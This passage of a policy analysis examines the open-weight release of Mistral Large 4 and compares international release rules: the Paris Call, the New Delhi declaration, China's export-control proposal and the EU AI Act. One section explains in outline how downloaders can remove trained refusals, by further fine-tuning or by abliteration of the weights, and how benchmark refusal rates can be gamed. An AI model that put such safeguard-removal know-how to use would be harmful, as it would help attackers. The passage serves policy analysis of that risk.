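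Large 4 is a mixture of experts, like Mixtral, and has about a trillion parameters. Early reports put the number active for each token at 49 billion. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 52 billion, counting the layers that turn text into numbers and back. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 2,000 gigabytes, compared with 14 for Mistral 7B. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, so most organisations would have to run it in a data centre or pay someone else to.

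Three weeks of monitored use give a developer a chance to notice misuse while it can still cut off users' access. But Mistral kept training the model during the preview. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The testers therefore spent at least part of the preview using a weaker model than the one Mistral published. A rule requiring tests before release would have to specify which version must be tested and how much further training is allowed before the tests must be repeated.

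Mistral released the model despite knowing of a security risk. Cornelißen reports that the company had observed since the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it planned to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Those later safeguards will not protect against an attacker who keeps the October weights. A staged release ought to have a rule for such findings, set in advance, such as a level of risk above which the weights stay private.

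It is also unclear who could have objected. Stanciuc writes that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. If French authorities were among them, they may have seen the model's cyber abilities before the public did, but permission to test the model would not in itself have allowed them to delay its release.

### How good is it?

The strongest open-weight competitors were Chinese. These are percentages, except for the Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability that the testing company Artificial Analysis reports in points:

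| Test | Large 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 41 | 31 | 40 | 21 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 19.7 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51 | 57 | 36 | 41 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 | 26 | 32 | 32 | – |

The first three rows come from Mistral's announcement of the weights and the last from Cornelißen. Large 4 narrowly led in programming, so Mistral had some basis for calling it the best open-weight model for code. It also tied with GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's coding agent index while using 47% fewer tokens per task. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred its code to GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's 64% of the time.

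These leads were small, and such results depend on the software around the model. Franzen (2026) made that point in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* about another coding test, on which Mistral's chart had put the preview just ahead of GLM-5.3. The leads were also short-lived, because the Chinese company Moonshot was due by 4 November to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

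On the index of general ability, Large 4 scored well below the Chinese models and less than half the 58 points of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic. The Cyber Index measures whether a model can find security flaws in software, prove that they are real and repair them. Large 4 scored 51% on it, far ahead of Beam, an American open-weight model, at 34%, but behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

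If Mistral had held Large 4 back, attackers could still have downloaded a Chinese model that did better on the same index. A rule adopted by France alone would have driven customers away from Mistral and done little for safety. A Chinese company could make the same argument whenever a French or American model is ahead, so the governments of the main open-weight developers would need to adopt any limit on publication together.

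### What a 96.6% refusal rate measures

When it released the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured in an open model. The preview had refused 95%, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three existing test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, while AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for models that can use tools over several steps. The comparison with DeepSeek is informative because the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The absolute figure is less informative, since about one request in thirty still succeeded and an attacker can rephrase and try again. The test sets are also public, so a developer can train a model to do well on them without making it equally resistant to other requests.

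A more basic difficulty is that attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Proving that a flaw is real usually means writing code that exploits it. Mistral noted that on a test requiring this, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused, while the Large 4 preview scored 82%. Mistral reasonably presented this as an advantage for defenders, because security teams need to do such work. But whether the model helps depends mostly on the request's wording and context. Someone who would be refused after announcing a crime may get help by claiming to be testing their own company's software.

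Anyone who has the weights can change the model as well as use it as published. Its tendency to refuse some requests comes from training and is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of programming, so Mistral cannot release the weights and keep control over refusals. A downloader can weaken this tendency by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies, and the model will keep most of its skill. Another method is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. With a model this large, either method requires powerful hardware, which would deter an amateur but not a well-funded criminal group or a state.

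After that, the 96.6% figure no longer applies to the model that is running. Any filters or account bans on Mistral's own service do not apply to downloaded copies. Trained refusals take more effort to remove than Mistral 7B's safety prompt did, but the person running the model can still choose to remove them.

A more useful test for a release decision would have testers remove the refusals themselves, as a capable attacker would, and then measure how much the model helps with an attack compared with models already available for download. The refusal rate would still be worth publishing as information for honest customers.

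### Nobody can switch it off

Mistral's main argument for publishing Large 4 is AI sovereignty. A company that rents a closed model depends on a provider that can refuse its requests, change the moderation rules or withdraw the model. Mistral argued that this dependence is particularly dangerous in security, because a company could lose access during an attack. Guillaume Lample, the company's chief scientist, told Ortiz (*Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, 2026) that open weights let companies build defences without fearing that the model will suddenly disappear.

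The near-zero scores of the leading closed models show that the restrictions on security work are real. The fear of withdrawal is also reasonable, as Mistral's own service shows. On 31 October, two days after releasing Large 4's weights, the company deprecated Large 3 and the six-month-old Medium 3.5, telling customers to use Large 4 for new work. Developers usually deprecate a hosted model before retiring it, but anyone who had downloaded Large 3 could keep using it.

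Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) described a model that "anyone" could download and run. That is true in practice, but the licence does not permit everyone to use it for every purpose. Cornelißen explains that the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License lets people use, change and pass on the model, commercially or not, with one main exception. A company that sells models as a service, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence for any commercial use.

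The licence defines such a service as one where outsiders reach the model through a hosted connection and have meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A bank can run Large 4 for its staff, and a software company can build it into a particular feature, but a cloud provider cannot offer it to customers without Mistral's agreement. The licence does not specify when customers who can type whatever they like have "meaningful control", so it is unclear whether products between these cases are allowed. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar restriction but applies it only to groups with revenue above $20 million. Mistral's has no such threshold, so it also applies to small European hosts.

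This weakens the sovereignty argument for the customers who need it most. A ministry with its own data centre can run Large 4 without anyone's continuing permission. A town council or a small hospital cannot buy eight B300s, so its independence depends on having several hosts to choose from, and Mistral decides who those hosts are. The council is protected from an American provider's change of policy, but not entirely from Mistral's. Even the ministry would run the model on American processors, though Nvidia cannot switch those off as easily as a company can close an account.

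Mistral cannot recall the published weights of Large 4. Unsloth, a company that adapts models for cheaper hardware, has put a converted copy online as *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, so people no longer depend on Mistral's own download page to get the model. Nobody can cut off users who already have a copy, whether they are hospitals or criminals. DeepSeek cannot recall its published weights either, so a European buyer concerned only about being cut off might as well choose the better Chinese model.

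Mistral has to add an argument about origin to give that buyer a reason to prefer Large 4. It says it trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres, with a clear lineage from start to finish. That could reassure a buyer who worries, as Anne Bouverot did before the summit, about political slant in Chinese models. But without the training data, the buyer cannot verify much of that lineage. Mistral does not treat Chinese origin as disqualifying, since its platform also offers the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

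## International rules on releasing models in 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. The declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations initially endorsed, required very little of its signatories.

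In a brief passage on open models, the declaration's signatories note that open-source AI applications and other accessible approaches can, where appropriate, make AI systems easier to expand and adapt. This is hardly a commitment to openness, since a cheap closed service could count as an accessible approach. The declaration sets no conditions for publishing weights, and its practical projects, such as a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks, are voluntary.

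Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still sign the declaration because it does not establish any such governance. The American signature is further evidence that open models were not the reason the United States did not sign in Paris.

### Who signed the Paris Call

President Macron tried again on 9 November 2026 with a smaller meeting, limited to the most capable AI models. About 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers attended in Paris or by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

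Published lists of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the same six countries plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI. One reason to trust the Dutch list more is that a signatory government published it with the full text. If the Dutch list is right, the United Kingdom signed a French text that was more specific about national security than the one it had turned down in 2025.

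Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. No Chinese company signed either, so the Paris Call does not cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or the other developers of the strongest open-weight models. Among the signatories, Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs publish weights, and Hugging Face runs the website where many people download them.

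### Testing, alerts and shutdown

The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold test methods as well as results. Developers also promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence also includes "as appropriate" and refers to existing practices, so a developer that already arranges some outside testing may not need to change anything.

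The Paris Call does not require developers to finish these tests before publishing a model's weights, and tests run after publication can only serve as a warning.

In a firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this adds depends on the country. Mistral already has to obey the EU's AI Act, while a company whose government has set no standards has none to follow.

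The heading on incident alerts commits everyone to information sharing and early warning, but in the text below it the signatories only recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments do commit to secure channels for whistleblowers. None of these provisions requires a developer to tell anyone that it is about to publish a very capable model.

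Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. After an open-weight model is released, most of what happens to it is outside the developer's control. If Mistral discovered in January 2027 that Large 4 was far better at attacking computers than it had thought, it could stop its own hosted service, take down its download page and ask Hugging Face to remove other copies. This would slow the model's spread, but anyone who already had the weights could keep using them. The commitment therefore applies to an open-weight model mainly before its weights are released, a period that for Large 4 included the three-week public preview.

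The Paris Call mentions open weights once. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove or get around safeguards, including by abliteration, which means editing the weights to suppress refusals. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. This is an advance on the Paris Statement, which endorsed open models without mentioning any danger in releasing them. But the developers don't commit to action on this risk, as they do on disclosure and shutdown.

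Mistral published Large 4's weights despite a known security risk, eleven days before signing. That release would probably have met the terms, since outsiders had tested the model and Mistral had disclosed the risk.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The text supports this criticism because it sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, no deadline and no penalty, and does not define a frontier model.

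The signatories argue that no state or company can manage these risks alone and that cooperation has to start somewhere. This argument has some merit, because a rule against publishing models above a certain level of danger would mean little if each laboratory measured danger differently. Comparable tests therefore have to come first, but the signatories set no date for agreeing on them, which makes it hard to hold anyone to the plan.

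### What changed in Macron's position

In February 2025 Macron focused on investment and wide access to AI. After the November 2026 meeting he wrote that AI was advancing very fast and posed real risks to "our collective security". He named three priorities, none of them about investment: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

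He had also changed his position on what to regulate. In 2023 he wanted the law to cover uses of the technology, not the technology itself. The Paris Call gives developers of frontier models responsibilities that apply regardless of how their customers use the models.

Like the codes of conduct for developers that France proposed with Germany and Italy in a 2023 paper, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) relies on commitments without penalties. Macron also continued to support access. The Paris Call opens with a shared interest in AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all", and its clause on abliteration protects open-weight development. France now accepts in writing that openness carries a risk, but it has not said when that risk should prevent a release.

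### Xi on openness and control

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness and control in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The first of the four views in the speech was that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The second asked for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable, and Xi ended by urging better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the first view as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that it was one of four, and concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

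China benefits from releasing open models. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, so Chinese companies struggle to train new models and serve millions of users at the same time. When a company publishes its weights, users can run the model on their own computers. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Developers abroad partly offset this gap by improving Chinese models for free.

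Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end China's model releases, because the state watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more likely trigger. French and American officials have reason to worry about the same attacks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an international norm on releases, but China could respond to the threat by restricting its own releases without any agreement.

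### Notice No. 48

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China's commerce ministry (2026) and science ministry proposed in Notice No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would exclude technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so they would not cover DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3.

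China's Ministry of Commerce plans to grant automatic export licences to companies that open-source AI technology, according to its spokesperson in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). Companies could in effect export as soon as they file. The ministry presents this as support for open-source innovation. Officials would have a record of each release, but no obvious opportunity to block it because of a test result.

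The Next Web's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a post on China's export controls by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, the controls apply to a large model if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. Du and Zhao (2026), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, a report for the business magazine Caixin, also give the 2 trillion figure. The capability threshold is unusual because it moves as competitors improve, so a model could be in the top ten when its developer files for a licence and out of it a month later.

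Whatever a model's size, the proposal would also restrict it if it was trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and ban its export if it was trained on "core data", the most sensitive category. Officials also plan to ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and to restrict technology that uses AI to find security flaws. Many general-purpose models can do some of both. The effect on open releases will depend on whether officials apply the last two controls only to specialised tools or also to general models that are good at this work.

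Customers abroad could still use a restricted Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the Chinese ministry does not count this as exporting the technology. Putting the model on a foreign customer's own servers generally would count, and would bring in the export authorities. The European approach is nearly the reverse, since the AI Act excuses some open models from paperwork. The Chinese approach is closer to what a release norm needs, because it treats handing over the weights as the step that cannot be undone.

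Under a temporary rule in force since 16 October, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of it. An open licence plausibly counts as licensing for use abroad. On the form, exporters give the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value of the deal. These fields suit a contract between two companies better than a free download, which has no known recipient and no price. The notice does not list safety test results among the main information to supply.

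DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, appear to have completed the process quickly. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October, six days after the notice, that both had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment, and The Next Web could not verify the post. If the account is accurate, officials had little time for serious safety testing and probably did not attempt any.

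The public comment period closed on 15 November. The notice gives no date for the final list, but a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that China could finish it before 2027 and publish guidance afterwards (Mercer, 2026, *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft*). Until the revised list takes effect, companies have to register but do not need the new licences.

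The Straits Times opinion piece *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its open models, but is not doing so. That is a fair reading for future models, and it weakens the sovereignty argument for building on Chinese weights, since a European company could keep the version it had downloaded but might not get the next one.

### Washington and Chinese open models

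The United States' 2025 plan encouraged American companies to publish their models, but the country has been less settled about Chinese ones. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China* (2026), a risk briefing by the consultancy AKE Group, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. According to the briefing, the release reopened a debate in Washington over whether to restrict open-weight models as the government already restricts advanced chips.

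A practical weakness of the comparison with chips is that officials can stop a chip shipment at the border, but the US government cannot stop a company in Beijing from putting a model online. It could ban American businesses from using or hosting the model, but criminals would ignore the ban, so the ban would do more to protect American developers from competition than to prevent attacks.

American officials have also tested Chinese models. Webster cites a joint analysis by the American and British governments that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind. Such testing could support an international norm, but this analysis came after the models' release, too late to affect the decision to publish them. The United States and China could raise the matter in a dialogue on AI. Caixin reported that they agreed in September 2026 to set one up, as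 part of a deal that also covered tariffs.

### Where Large 4 would fall

Mistral Large 4 shows how far apart the European and Chinese thresholds are. By the same rule of thumb as for Mixtral, C ≈ 6 × N × D, Large 4's 52 billion active parameters would take it to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after this many training tokens:

D ≈ 10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13

Large 4 would reach 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on about 32 trillion tokens. That amount is realistic, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on roughly 36 trillion in 2025. Training Large 4 on as many tokens as Qwen3 would have used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach the Chinese threshold of 10^26, it would need about 320 trillion tokens.

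Large 4 also falls below the Chinese size threshold, with about a trillion parameters in total, only half the number required. Its modest score for general ability makes a place in the global top ten unlikely, though it would rank higher on programming alone. The same model could therefore face the AI Act's strictest duties in Europe but could need no export licence on grounds of size, compute or rank if a Chinese company had built it. Kimi K3 would have exceeded the Chinese size limit regardless of its training compute.

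The estimate is rough. Using the early reports' figure of 49 billion active parameters moves the point at which the model would cross the European threshold to about 34 trillion tokens. The formula also leaves out some of the computation for long texts, and it doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because the model generates many of its own training examples. Mistral's further training during the preview would also have added to the total. Without the number of tokens, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is above the European threshold.

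Compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. A capability test such as China's top ten avoids this problem, but someone has to choose and run the tests.

### The instruments compared

Of the five instruments, only the AI Act combines a threshold with safety testing and penalties. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must also notify the European Commission within two weeks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though this would not affect copies already downloaded.

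| Instrument | Threshold | Test before release | Notification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Statement (February 2025) | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | None | None | None | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | "Frontier models", undefined | Outside tests "where appropriate", not tied to release | Sharing of serious incidents encouraged; none for releases | None |
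| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | Developer must evaluate the model and reduce its risks; no official approval needed | To the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; serious incidents | Fines; the Commission can request withdrawal or recall |
| Chinese proposal (October 2026) | Reportedly 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | None in the notice | Registration before export, already in force | Export licences once final, automatic for open releases |
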